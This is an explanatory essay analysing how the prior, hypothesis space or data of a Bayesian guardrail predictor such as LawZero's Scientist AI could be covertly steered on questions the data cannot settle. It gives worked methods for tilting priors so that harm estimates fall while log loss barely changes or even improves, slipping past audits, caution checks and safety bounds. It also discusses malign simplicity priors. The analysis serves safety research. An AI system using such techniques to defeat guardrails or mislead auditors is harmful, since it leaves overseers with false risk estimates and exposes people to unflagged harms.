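# Covert steering of AI predictions through the choice of prior and hypothesis space

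## How a Bayesian predictor turns a prior and data into an answer

A Bayesian predictor is an AI system that takes a statement, such as "this compound damages the liver", and returns the probability that the statement is true. It is not built to pursue goals. It calculates the probability by weighing hypotheses, which are candidate accounts of how the world works. The weight of a hypothesis depends on both how well it accounts for the data and the prior, which is the weight it had before the data came in. Somebody has to choose both the prior and the hypothesis space, which is the set of hypotheses that can receive any weight.

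Steering means choosing the prior, the hypothesis space or the data to move particular answers in a direction somebody wants. It can stay covert because the data do not settle every question. On the unsettled questions, a predictor can fit every observation ever made and still give the answer its maker preferred.

### Bayes' rule and a bag of coins

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to change the weights when data arrive. Its simplest form uses odds. If a hypothesis has a probability of 0.75, its odds against the alternative are 3 to 1. For any two hypotheses,

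posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities before the data are observed, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterward. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data, and the likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by the other's.

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) gives an example. A bag holds 101 fair coins and one unfair coin that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. The prior odds that the coin is unfair are 1 to 101. The probability of ten heads is 1 for the unfair coin and 1 in 1,024 for a fair one, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1,024 to 101, or a probability of about 0.91 that the coin is unfair.

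Most questions put to a predictor are about what the hypotheses predict, such as whether the next flip will land heads, rather than which hypothesis is true. The predictor averages the hypotheses' answers, weighting each by its hypothesis's posterior probability. The unfair coin has a weight of 0.91 and makes heads certain, while the fair coins share a weight of 0.09 and make heads an even chance, so the predicted probability of heads is about 0.955.

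A predictor can also be scored on how well it anticipated the data, usually by log loss, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An outcome it gave a probability of one half adds one bit to the loss, and an outcome it gave one quarter adds two. From here on, "fit to data" means this score for the whole predictor, including its prior (statisticians call the underlying probability the marginal likelihood). Before any flips, the predictor with the correct prior for the bag gave ten heads in a row a probability of about 0.0108, so its loss on the ten heads was 6.5 bits. A predictor certain that every coin was fair would have had a loss of 10 bits.

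Data can correct a bad prior when the hypotheses make different predictions about the data. Owhadi and colleagues consider someone who wrongly believes that the bag holds a million coins, and observe that enough flips will still lead to the right conclusion. This person gives the unfair coin a probability of only 0.1% after ten heads, but 51% after twenty and above 99.9% after thirty. The bad prior also worsens the score, losing about 10 bits on the first ten heads where the correct prior would have lost 6.5. Anyone who used such a prior to steer a predictor on this question would therefore worsen its fit to the data, and with enough flips the predictor would reach the right answer anyway.

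### Questions on which the data are silent

Suppose instead that the odd coin in the bag is either a plain coin that always lands heads or a trick coin that lands heads for its first thousand flips and tails after that. Ten heads have a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds between the two coins equal the prior odds.

Hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to all the data observed so far. A data-silent query is a question that such hypotheses answer differently, such as "Will flip 1,001 land heads?" The predictor answers 95.5% if the prior gives all of the odd coin's weight to the plain coin, and 4.5% if it gives all of that weight to the trick coin. The loss in fit is 6.5 bits however the prior divides the weight between the two, so checking the predictor against the ten flips would not reveal which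 prior was in use.

More data could distinguish between hypotheses that the current data cannot. In this example, a thousand and one flips would be enough. But many important practical questions concern events that nobody has observed and nobody wants to cause as a test, such as the failure of a reactor design or the harm from releasing an organism.

Rare events raise a milder form of the same difficulty, because data could in principle inform the answer but in practice barely do. Owhadi and colleagues compare two distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. One is a bell curve, and the other puts as much probability as mathematically possible on extreme values. A value six or more standard deviations from the mean is about 14 million times more likely under the second. They concede that the comparison is almost perversely extreme, because a moderate sample would show that the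 second distribution is nothing like a bell curve. Their more realistic worry is a distribution that looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails, where catastrophes fall. A sample of reasonable size may not distinguish it from a bell curve.

### Scientist AI

The problem has been stated most directly for Scientist AI, a predictor proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit where he is scientific director. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present it as an alternative to AI agents, which are systems that act in the world to reach goals. They argue that training an AI to imitate people or to win approval can give it goals that nobody specified, and that a system trained only to explain data and estimate probabilities would be much less likely to acquire such goals. The prior in their design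 favours short hypotheses, halving a hypothesis's weight for each additional bit needed to write it in some chosen language.

A technical specification followed in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It defines a query as a statement paired with a context in which to judge it. The statement must be true or false, so "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies but "Hello!" does not. The system returns its estimate of the posterior probability of the statement given the context and the training data. The hypotheses behind this estimate are causal models, in effect programs that specify how each fact about the world depends on others.

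No computer can average over all such programs, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. It can do this directly or through intermediate statements. In the second case, a component called the Explainer proposes a set of statements that might be relevant to the query, the network assigns them probabilities, and the system averages over several such sets. Training pushes the network towards the posterior, which the designers regard as the one correct answer to each query.

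Text is a particular problem for such a system because much of what people write is false or meant to persuade. The design addresses this with contextualization, which transforms the training data so that every record takes one of two forms. A factual record reports a direct measurement, the output of a program that was actually run, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records only that a named source made a claim, and when and where. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview. Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but a predictor can safely learn that he wrote it, because that is true.

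The system must then also infer whether the claim itself is true. When it explains why somebody wrote a sentence, one candidate explanation must be that the sentence is true. If the internet filled up with pages asserting that the Earth is flat, a model trained to continue text would become more likely to assert it. A contextualized predictor would have to look for the best explanation of the pages. A flat Earth would explain them, but so would a community of people who believe in one, and the second hypothesis fits the rest of the data far better. Explaining text in this way also offers some protection against text planted to mislead.

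The first planned use is as a guardrail. When an AI agent proposes an output or action, the predictor estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and the surrounding software blocks it if the estimate passes a threshold. The 2026 specification gives a more exact rule for the predictor's own answers. The designer names a harmful event, and the system estimates the log-odds of that event (the logarithm of its odds) twice, once supposing that it releases the answer and once supposing that it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by a threshold amount or more, the system returns no prediction.

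In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave a safety reason for averaging over hypotheses in this setting. When two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, ordinary training may settle on either, and the system may be confidently wrong. A Bayesian predictor has the advantage of keeping both, but on a data-silent query the prior determines how much weight each gets in the average. Suppose one hypothesis puts the probability of harm at 20%, an equally well-fitting rival puts it at 0.1%, and the guardrail blocks any action above 1%. Equal prior weights give an estimate of about 10%, so the guardrail blocks the action. Prior weights of 99 to 1 in favour of the milder hypothesis give an estimate of 0.3%, so the guardrail allows it.

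Most of this system is still a design. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried the relevant inference methods only on small hypotheses in particular domains. The July 2026 specification defines what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and its accuracy claims rest partly on assumptions that Bengio and colleagues leave for future experiments to test. In an interview with 80,000 Hours earlier in 2026, Bengio agreed that the plan was to soon train a rough early version that the mathematical guarantees would probably not cover. LawZero's 2026 overview describes the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

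### Who might steer, and what steering is not

The organisation that develops a predictor has the most ways to steer its predictions. It chooses the prior and the hypothesis space, gathers the data, and defines harm for the guardrail. It may also have strong motives for steering the predictions. In the same interview, Bengio said that a small group using AI to concentrate power was probably a more likely catastrophe than humans losing control of AI.

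An insider acting alone, without the organisation's knowledge, has less access. An engineer might control the code that sorts records into facts and claims, or the language the system uses to measure the length of hypotheses. The engineer would also have to get any change past colleagues.

An outside supplier of data cannot change the prior, but it can plant false records or withhold true ones, and withholding may be harder to notice. Suppose a manufacturer owns the only study that would distinguish between two hypotheses about its product. If it withholds the study, a question that data could have answered becomes a data-silent query, and a prior that already favors the manufacturer will produce an answer that does too.

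Steering differs from honest error in its origin, and the difference may not be visible in the predictions. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest when its outputs depend only on the prior, the hypotheses and the data, and not on what the answers will bring about. They accept that an honest predictor can be wrong because the data are thin or the prior is bad. By this definition, a steered predictor is also honest. Two developers might adopt the same prior, one because it seemed the simplest and the other because it would get a product cleared for sale. Over many questions, the direction of the mistakes may distinguish steering from honest error, since there is no particular reason for honest errors to keep favouring the same party. In misuse, by contrast, the predictor is sound and its answers are accurate, but a user puts them to a bad purpose, such as making a weapon.

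Covert steering through the prior differs from a goal that the AI forms by itself, which is the danger Scientist AI is meant to remove. The main theorem in the 2026 specification bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, and the bound is small if such predictors are rare to begin with and training does not favour them. The reasoning is that a predictor pursuing a harmful goal would have to depart from the posterior by understating risks in a coordinated way across many queries. Training would penalise those departures, and it never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

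Someone who controls the prior or the data can steer even a predictor that matches the posterior exactly, because they can change the posterior itself. Bengio and colleagues name an engineered prior or data-collection process as a separate concern, and their safety case assumes that both are constructed neutrally. They expect that selecting data to produce a chosen effect would be difficult, and they leave such attacks outside their analysis. These attacks would also distort the theorem's measure of how dangerous a predictor is, because that measure uses the same posterior that the predictor learns to match. If someone has arranged for the posterior to understate a harm, a perfectly trained predictor will understate it too, and the measure of its danger will be too low.

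## What the uniqueness claim assumes about the prior

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argued that a Scientist AI could not choose its answers. Each query has a single correct probability "according to the world model", meaning the set of hypotheses with their posterior weights. A fully trained predictor could not adjust an answer to influence events, because any departure from that probability would count as a training error.

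### One correct answer for each prior

The uniqueness claim is mathematically sound except when the condition is impossible. A conditional probability is the probability that the condition and the answer both hold, divided by the probability that the condition holds. If the condition is impossible, both probabilities are zero, so the ratio is undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden goal could influence the answers in such cases, so they want to exclude contradictory queries.

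Releasing a prediction can change what happens, which creates a different kind of freedom in what to predict. A published price forecast can move the market, and several forecasts might each come true if released. The 2026 specification treats the release as an intervention, which keeps the posterior unique. The software around the predictor then chooses among the self-fulfilling forecasts, using explicit criteria that others can audit.

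Who chose the prior is a separate issue from both problems. Bayes' rule gives one answer for each combination of prior, data and query, so a different prior gives a different answer that is just as unique. In the guardrail example above, the only correct estimate of harm is 10% under equal prior weights and 0.3% under weights of 99 to 1. The network therefore can't choose its answer, but the developer can still choose the prior. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described the target posterior as "assuming somebody gives us a fairly uninformed flat prior".

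*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a deterministic rule for handling self-fulfilling predictions and treats sensitivity to the prior as a matter for robust Bayesian statistics. Statisticians in that field use a set of priors and report the range of answers. A set containing both priors from the guardrail example would give a range of 0.3% to 10%, which shows how much the answer depends on the prior.

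### Ten bits of hidden agenda

Bengio and colleagues also considered whether a hypothesis could explain the data while carrying a hidden agenda. They argued that their preference for short hypotheses would count heavily against it, because describing an agent with goals takes extra bits. Ten extra bits would cut the hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more. The agenda would also tend to worsen the hypothesis's predictions, partly because planning uses computation that could have gone into explaining the data. They call this a double penalty, but say the threat needs more research.

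The first penalty depends on the language used to measure the length of hypotheses. The designer of a description language can give a favoured mechanism a short name, as programmers do for routines they expect to use often. If a two-bit name replaces the ten bits, the penalty falls from 1,024 to 4. The 2025 proposal describes the choice of language as an important question and leaves it open.

More importantly, a hypothesis can be useful for steering without containing an agent. The two hypotheses in the guardrail example could be programs that differ only in one number, have the same length and fit the data equally well. Neither penalty would then apply to the milder one. The person who favoured that hypothesis has an agenda, which need not appear in the hypothesis itself.

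Even an honestly chosen simplicity prior has critics. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano criticized the one devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, arguing that some short programs that predict the data well may simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who could have reasons to distort the predictions. A later post, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, contends that the conclusion does not depend on the details of Solomonoff's prior. If that is right, switching to another measure of simplicity may not remove the problem.

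### What counts as a neutral prior

The 2026 specification by Bengio and colleagues puts two formal conditions on the prior. Every causal model in the hypothesis space must have a positive weight, and the random noise in those models must be independent. Because no evidence can raise a weight of zero, the first condition keeps it possible for a hypothesis that starts far behind to catch up. But it sets no minimum weight, so a designer could give an unwelcome hypothesis a weight of one in 10³⁰ and still comply. Some unevenness is unavoidable when there are infinitely many competing hypotheses, because equal positive weights would add up to more than one.

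A separate condition is that the growing dataset must eventually reveal everything about the causal models that observation can reveal. This would gradually reduce the effect of a bad prior wherever observations can distinguish the hypotheses, but Bengio and colleagues note that some models in their class cannot be distinguished. In one of their example models, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and in the other, its mass in pounds determines its mass in kilograms. Both models fit the same records, but they predict different results if someone could change one of the numbers directly. The guardrail requires a prediction of this type, because it compares what would follow from releasing an answer with what would follow from withholding it.

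Beyond the formal conditions, Bengio and colleagues remark that they intend the prior to be "broad and epistemically neutral", and they give a prior based on description length as an example. Bengio's talk instead uses a flat prior, which would give every hypothesis the same weight. The two priors can give different answers to a query about which the data provide no evidence.

Equal weights are not obviously neutral either. If the two hypotheses are that a compound is harmless and that it is harmful, equal weights give harm a prior probability of one half. If harm is split into liver, kidney and heart damage, equal weights on the resulting four hypotheses give it three quarters. *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* (2026) shows that in statistical tests with equal weights, the posterior likewise depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Equal weights also favour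 specific hypotheses, because a narrow one receives as much weight as a broad one. The paper's remedy is to derive all the weights from a single distribution over the underlying parameters, so that splitting a hypothesis no longer changes the result. Somebody still has to choose that distribution, so a developer who wants a particular answer may have several priors to pick from, each of which can reasonably be called neutral.

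### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues next define what it means for a predictor to have no stake in the future. They consider ways of reshuffling the possible worlds that leave the past as it was and preserve the prior probability of every event. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every such reshuffle:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Here Q(y | x) is the predictor's probability for statement y in context x, and σ is the reshuffle. In the simplest case, σ swaps heads and tails on an untossed fair coin. A consequence-invariant predictor must give both sides the same probability, so it cannot assign heads a higher probability to bring heads about.

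The main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and any announced probability between one quarter and three quarters becomes the true one. A predictor with a goal could announce whichever probability pulled the marker towards a chosen point, but a consequence-invariant predictor could not, because any pull towards a point ten steps to the right would have to come with an equal pull towards the point ten steps to the left.

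This protection depends on a prior that treats all possible announcements as equally likely. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues consider a prior that is certain of one particular set of self-fulfilling announcements. Under that prior, a predictor that made those announcements would also be consequence-invariant. They conclude that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies must be sensitive to the prior.

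The proof that the posterior is consequence-invariant takes only a few lines. Write P₀ for the prior, Pₙ for the posterior and D for the data. The data lie in the past, so a reshuffle leaves them unchanged, and by definition it also preserves prior probabilities. Therefore

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = Pₙ(y | x).

No step assumes that P₀ is neutral, so a steered prior produces a consequence-invariant posterior just as a neutral one does. Consequence invariance does not constrain how the prior divides weight between hypotheses, because the specification requires a reshuffle to leave the hypotheses unchanged. No reshuffle can therefore turn a world where one hypothesis is true into a world where its rival is true. If two hypotheses disagree about whether a reactor will fail, the prior could weight them equally or at 99 to 1, and the posterior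 would be consequence-invariant either way. Bengio and colleagues write that the definition provides "neutrality only up to the evenness of the prior".

A developer who designs the prior to steer predictions can also follow the rule against rewarding the network for the consequences of its answers, because the network is rewarded only for matching the steered posterior. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the specification, says that the predictor has no incentive to influence what happens next. That would remain true of a predictor with a steered prior, even if its developer had such an incentive. LawZero also says that the safety case does not by itself cover deliberate human misuse.

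### The bound on dangerous predictors

A real network will only approximate the posterior, so Bengio and colleagues also try to show that an imperfect predictor is unlikely to be dangerous. They compare the log-odds of a specified harm if the predictor answers queries behind the guardrail with the log-odds if it never answers. They call the predictor dangerous if answering increases the log-odds by more than a limit the designer sets.

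They then group all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss, which measures distance from the posterior. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts from random settings, and let C be the largest factor by which training can raise that fraction within a band. The theorem states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

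If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof averages over the bands, so the safety case depends on the argument that C and R are small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio compares this to winning at Go by playing at random. If one move in a hundred is good enough, the probability of a hundred good moves in a row is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 specification gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues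 say these figures are only illustrative and that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. They expect C to be small because training gives no signal that points towards dangerous predictors.

This reasoning applies to errors that arise by accident. R is a fraction of randomly initialised networks, so it does not measure how hard it would be for someone to steer the predictions by deliberately choosing the prior. Nor would a designer have to coordinate thousands of separate errors. Suppose the data cannot settle whether long emotional dependence on a chatbot harms healthy users, and the prior strongly favours the hypothesis that it does not. The posterior estimates of harm could then be lower on all 10,000 turns. A network that matched these estimates would incur no training loss, while one that gave higher estimates would be penalised for departing from the posterior.

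A steered prior also distorts the theorem's measure of danger. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the predictor never answers, and the designer's limit is a tenfold increase in the odds of harm. One hypothesis implies that answering raises the probability to 20%, while a rival that fits the data equally well implies that it stays at 0.1%. If the two hypotheses have equal weight, answering multiplies the odds of harm by about 112, so the predictor counts as dangerous. If the rival has 99 times the weight of the first, answering multiplies the odds by about 3, and the same predictor counts as safe.

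### Guardrail adequacy

The theorem limits the chance that an imperfect predictor is dangerous, but the posterior must also be safe to deploy. Bengio and colleagues call this guardrail adequacy and list it as an additional assumption. It requires that all the answers released under an exact posterior, taken together, raise the log-odds of harm by no more than the designer's limit.

A threshold on each answer does not guarantee this. If each answer can raise the natural log-odds of harm by almost 0.01, and the increases add up, a thousand answers could raise them by almost 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

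Guardrail adequacy also supports a simpler safety argument that does not need C to be small. With enough computation the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe to deploy, the predictor eventually will be too. Under a steered prior, however, more computation only brings the predictor closer to the steered answers. The adequacy check would not reveal this, because it estimates harm using the same posterior. Detecting it would require estimating harm with a posterior built from a different prior.

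### Why the designers expect a broad prior to be safe

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the gap by listing neutral construction of the prior and data as one of four ingredients of the full safety case, but they give no formal test of whether a prior is neutral.

Bengio and colleagues do offer an intuition for expecting a broad prior based on description length to be safe. Most mechanisms that a program could describe lack the coordinated structure needed to bring about a difficult harm, so mechanisms that have it should occupy only a small part of the hypothesis space. They also use this intuition to motivate the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare.

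They also consider that a hypothesis involving a malicious agent might come to dominate the posterior. They expect that people could discover this by asking the predictor how it explains the data. The guardrail would also withhold more answers, because such a posterior would assign a high probability to the harms the agent would cause.

These reasons are somewhat persuasive when somebody chose the prior without regard to its effect on particular answers. They offer much less protection against a prior designed to understate a harm. If asked, a predictor with such a prior could explain its answer with an ordinary hypothesis that involves no malicious agent, and its low estimate of harm would make the guardrail more permissive.

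## Raising the weight of a hypothesis the data cannot test

Suppose a company plans to release an engineered bacterium on farmland at a density of 10 grams per square metre. Researchers have seen no damage on trial plots, but they have only tested densities of up to 1 gram. One hypothesis, T, fits all the trial results. Under T, the bacterium damages soil only above some threshold density higher than 1 gram. The other hypotheses give the trial results such a low probability that even their combined contribution makes no difference. T had a prior of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

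T covers two narrower hypotheses. Under T1, the threshold is above 10 grams, so the planned release is harmless. Under T2, it is between 1 and 10 grams, so the release does harm. A baseline prior is a published prior that others can compare a predictor's answers against. In this example, it splits T's weight evenly between T1 and T2. After the trials, T has practically all the posterior weight, and the predictor gives harm a probability of 0.5.

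### A ratio that the trials cannot change

In logarithmic form, Bayes' rule adds the evidence from each trial to the prior log-odds between T1 and T2. The evidence, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. T1 and T2 give every trial result the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and each trial adds zero bits. A thousand more trials at 1 gram would leave the odds unchanged. The posterior will keep whatever ratio the designer writes into the prior for as long as the two hypotheses give the same probability to every observation.

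If the designer splits T's weight 99 to 1 in favour of T1, the probability of harm falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The fit to the trial results stays the same because T1 and T2 give those results the same likelihood, 2⁻²⁰. Weighting that likelihood by the new priors gives 0.99 × 2⁻²⁰ + 0.01 × 2⁻²⁰, which is still 2⁻²⁰, so an auditor would find no difference in log loss.

Statisticians would say that the trials do not identify the threshold. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the general result. If the data y can identify a quantity θ₁ but not a quantity θ₂, then for any given value of θ₁ the data add nothing to prior knowledge of θ₂. The posterior therefore splits into two factors:

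p(θ₁, θ₂ | y) = p(θ₁ | y) × p(θ₂ | θ₁).

The data affect only p(θ₁ | y). The other factor comes from the prior, exactly as the designer wrote it. *The Bayesian Way* adds that many analysts overlook this and report interval estimates for quantities that their data cannot identify.

### A better fit with a worse answer

A cruder change moves the answer much further. If the designer puts half of the total prior probability directly on T1 and halves every existing weight, T2 has a weight of 2⁻²² and T1 has slightly more than one half. After the trials, the probability of harm is then about 5 in 10 million.

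This change improves the fit. Under the baseline prior, the predictor gave the trial results a probability of 2⁻²⁰ times T's likelihood. Under the steered prior, it gives them about half of T's likelihood, which is about 2¹⁹ (roughly 524,000) times as much, so its loss is about 19 bits lower. On Harold Jeffreys's scale for comparing hypotheses, a factor above 100 is decisive. An auditor who compared the two priors by fit alone would choose the steered one.

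The improvement comes from giving more weight to T, and it would be the same if the designer had favoured T2.

| Change to the baseline prior | Probability of harm | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | None |
| T's weight split 99 to 1 in favour of T1 | 0.01 | None |
| Half of all prior weight put on T1 | 0.0000005 | 19 bits lower |
| Half of all prior weight put on T, split evenly | 0.5 | 19 bits lower |
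| Half of all prior weight put on T2 | 0.9999995 | 19 bits lower |

To gain the 19 bits, the designer has to know that T will fit the trials. A designer who chooses the prior after seeing the results already knows this.

In their 2026 specification, Bengio and colleagues define a standard called epistemic caution to catch overconfident answers. A predictor fails it on a query if its answer is close to certain when the posterior is not. At one setting, the predictor fails if it gives harm a probability below 1% when the posterior probability is above 2%. The test uses the predictor's own target posterior, which under the steered prior is just as close to certainty as the answer. An answer of 5 in 10 million therefore passes, although it would fail against the baseline posterior of 0.5.

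### The most that tampering can cost in fit

A general bound covers designers who do not know which hypothesis will fit. Let P be the baseline prior and R any other prior, however biased. The designer gives R a share e of the weight and leaves P the rest:

new prior = (1 − e) × P + e × R.

Write m(P) for the probability that a predictor with prior P gives to the whole dataset, and m(R) for the same quantity under R. A predictor averages over its hypotheses, so the mixture gives the dataset a probability of

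m(new) = (1 − e) × m(P) + e × m(R).

Since m(R) cannot be negative, m(new) is at least (1 − e) × m(P). Taking negative base-2 logarithms gives

loss(new) ≤ loss(P) + log₂(1/(1 − e)).

The tampering adds at most 1 bit to the total loss if e is one half, and at most 6.6 bits if e is 0.99, however large the dataset is. Over a million records, 1 bit averages to a millionth of a bit per record, so an auditor who looked only at the average loss would probably miss the tampering.

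The designer pays the full amount only if the tampering fails. If R gives the data a probability of zero, the data remove R from the posterior, and every answer is the same as under the baseline. To see what happens in other cases, let w be the share of posterior weight that comes from R. The baseline's share is then 1 − w = (1 − e) × m(P) / m(new), and rearranging this gives the exact change in loss:

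loss(new) − loss(P) = log₂(1/(1 − e)) − log₂(1/(1 − w)).

For a given e, the tampering worsens the fit less as R contributes more to the posterior, and it improves the fit once w is larger than e. In the example with half of the prior on T1, e is one half and 1 − w is about 2⁻²⁰, so the change is 1 − 20 = −19 bits, as before.

A designer who cannot guess which hypothesis will fit may still be able to steer without raising the loss. Suppose every hypothesis has a harmless and a harmful version, with equal baseline weights and the same fit to all available data. Let R be a copy of the baseline that moves the weight of each harmful version to the matching harmless one. R fits as well as the baseline, so w equals e and the loss does not change. With e at 0.98, the probability of harm falls from 0.5 to 0.01, whichever hypothesis fits.

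These changes to the prior are large, but a designer can also reverse an answer with much smaller changes made where the answer is most sensitive to them.

### Weak evidence against the wanted answer

Steering can also work when the data favour one side only slightly. Suppose each trial also measures a soil enzyme, which rises with a probability of 50% under T1 and 56% under T2. If T2 is true, an average trial provides about 0.01 bit of evidence for it, which multiplies the odds by only 1.007. At that rate, a thousand trials would provide 10 bits, which would turn even odds into 1,024 to 1 and raise the probability of harm from 50% to 99.9%.

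A prior tilted 1,024 to 1 towards T1 cancels all of this evidence and returns the probability of harm to 0.5. The fit is then 8 bits worse than with an even split, or 0.008 bits per trial. A tilt of about 100,000 to 1 would lower the probability to 0.01 and make the fit 9 bits worse than with the even split. The fit worsens so little between the two tilts because even a prior that gave T2 no weight would be only about 9 bits worse. T1 fits the trials 10 bits worse than T2, and the even split already loses about 1 bit by giving T2 only half of T's weight.

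The designer can hide this loss by increasing the total weight of T. Raising it from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ improves the steered predictor's score by 10 bits. The tilt of 1,024 to 1 worsens the score by 8 bits, so the steered predictor still scores 2 bits better than the baseline. An auditor would have to compare T1 with T2 directly to find the problem.

Strong evidence is much harder to cancel. If each of the thousand trials favoured T2 by a full bit, the designer would need a tilt of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 to return the answer to 0.5. The fit would worsen by almost 1,000 bits, and raising the weight of T could recover at most 20 of them.

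### What new data can undo

A tilt in the prior amounts to a fixed number of bits, so enough evidence can cancel it wherever T1 and T2 make different predictions. Returning the odds to even takes 6.6 bits after a tilt of 99 to 1, and about 21 bits after the designer has put half of all prior weight on T1. Twenty-one observations, each twice as likely under T2 as under T1, would cancel the larger tilt. T1 rules out damage at 5 grams, so a single damaged plot in a trial at that density would refute T1 whatever the tilt, unless the designer had given T2 a prior of exactly zero.

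The prior can also affect whether anyone runs that trial. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest that a Scientist AI could help choose experiments, favouring those that would provide the most information about the competing hypotheses. An experiment that settled whether T1 or T2 was true would provide an average of 1 bit under the even split, but only 0.08 bits under the 99-to-1 split and about 0.00001 bits with half of all prior weight on T1. A steered predictor would therefore rank the most useful experiment near the bottom.

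The decision can determine which data arrive. If the predictor understates the harm, the company goes ahead with the release and the damage eventually refutes T1, but too late to prevent the harm. Steering in the opposite direction may last longer. If a competitor arranged for the predictor to overstate the harm, a guardrail would block the release, and nobody would make the observation that could expose the error.

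Observation cannot settle some questions. Bengio and colleagues class agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and say that one can generally do no better than infer their probability. Two hypotheses might give the same account of everything an official has done or will do, and differ only in whether the official meant to deceive. The specification's requirement for informative data would not determine which is right, because it covers only what observable facts can reveal.

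Indirect evidence sometimes helps, but its effect may also depend on the prior. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that data can be informative about a quantity they do not identify if the prior links it to one they do identify. Suppose T1 and T2 both leave open how fast the bacterium spreads, and the trials show that it spreads fast. If the prior gives fast spread a probability of 80% under T2 and 20% under T1, the result raises the probability of harm from 50% to 80%. If the designer swaps the two figures, the same result lowers it to 20%. If both figures are 50%, it stays at 50%. All three priors gave fast spread an overall probability of 50%, so they fit the result equally well. A designer could then present the steered answer as something the trials had shown.

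### Grue and equivalent hypotheses

Philosophers call the general problem underdetermination, because the data do not determine which hypothesis is true. A well-known example is the colour word "grue", which Nelson Goodman introduced in the 1950s. An object is grue if someone observes it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. The trick coin that lands heads a thousand times and then tails has the same structure.

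Goodman argued that we cannot reject grue just because its definition mentions a date, since which colour words need a date in their definitions depends on the language. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for objects that are blue if someone observes them before the date and green otherwise. A person whose basic colour words were grue and bleen would need the date to define green, as "grue if first observed before the date, and bleen otherwise". Goodman's solution was to favour words that people had already used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. The philosopher Richard Swinburne instead distinguished the two words by whether a person must know the date to apply them, since one can tell without it whether an object is green but not whether it is grue.

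Neither solution helps to choose between T1 and T2. Both hypotheses use equally entrenched terms (density, threshold and damage), and neither mentions a date. A requirement in the 2026 specification would exclude many hypotheses like grue, but it doesn't help here either. Bengio and colleagues require every future event to follow a causal mechanism that already governs some past event, which formalises the assumption that the laws of nature do not change. T1 and T2 both meet this requirement, since under each of them the threshold has always been the same and the trials never reached it.

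Philosophers also discuss hypotheses that no possible observation could distinguish. In Newton's mechanics, for example, a universe at rest would look the same from the inside as one drifting at a constant velocity. Shifting prior weight between two such hypotheses cannot change a prediction about whether the release will damage the soil, because they agree about everything anyone could ever observe. To steer a practical decision, a designer needs hypotheses that agree about past observations but disagree about what an untried action would do. An observation could in principle decide between them, but often only after somebody has taken the action.

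### What simplicity settles

A defender of the simplicity prior could object that the designer cannot choose the ratio, because the lengths of T1 and T2 in bits determine it.

Penalising hypotheses by description length works well against grue. Specifying one day in the next three centuries takes about 17 bits, so the prior odds against a colour change on that day are more than 100,000 to 1, before counting the rest of the rule. Elaborate extra mechanisms also take many bits to describe, although the number depends on the description language.

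A standard theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. If one c-bit program translates descriptions from one language into another, and a second c-bit program translates them back, the shortest description of a hypothesis can differ by at most c bits between the two languages. Defenders of simplicity priors find this reassuring because growing evidence eventually outweighs any fixed number of bits, but no evidence accumulates between T1 and T2. The difference also does not have to be large to matter, since a ratio of 99 to 1 corresponds to 6.6 bits, less than the 7 bits in one ASCII character.

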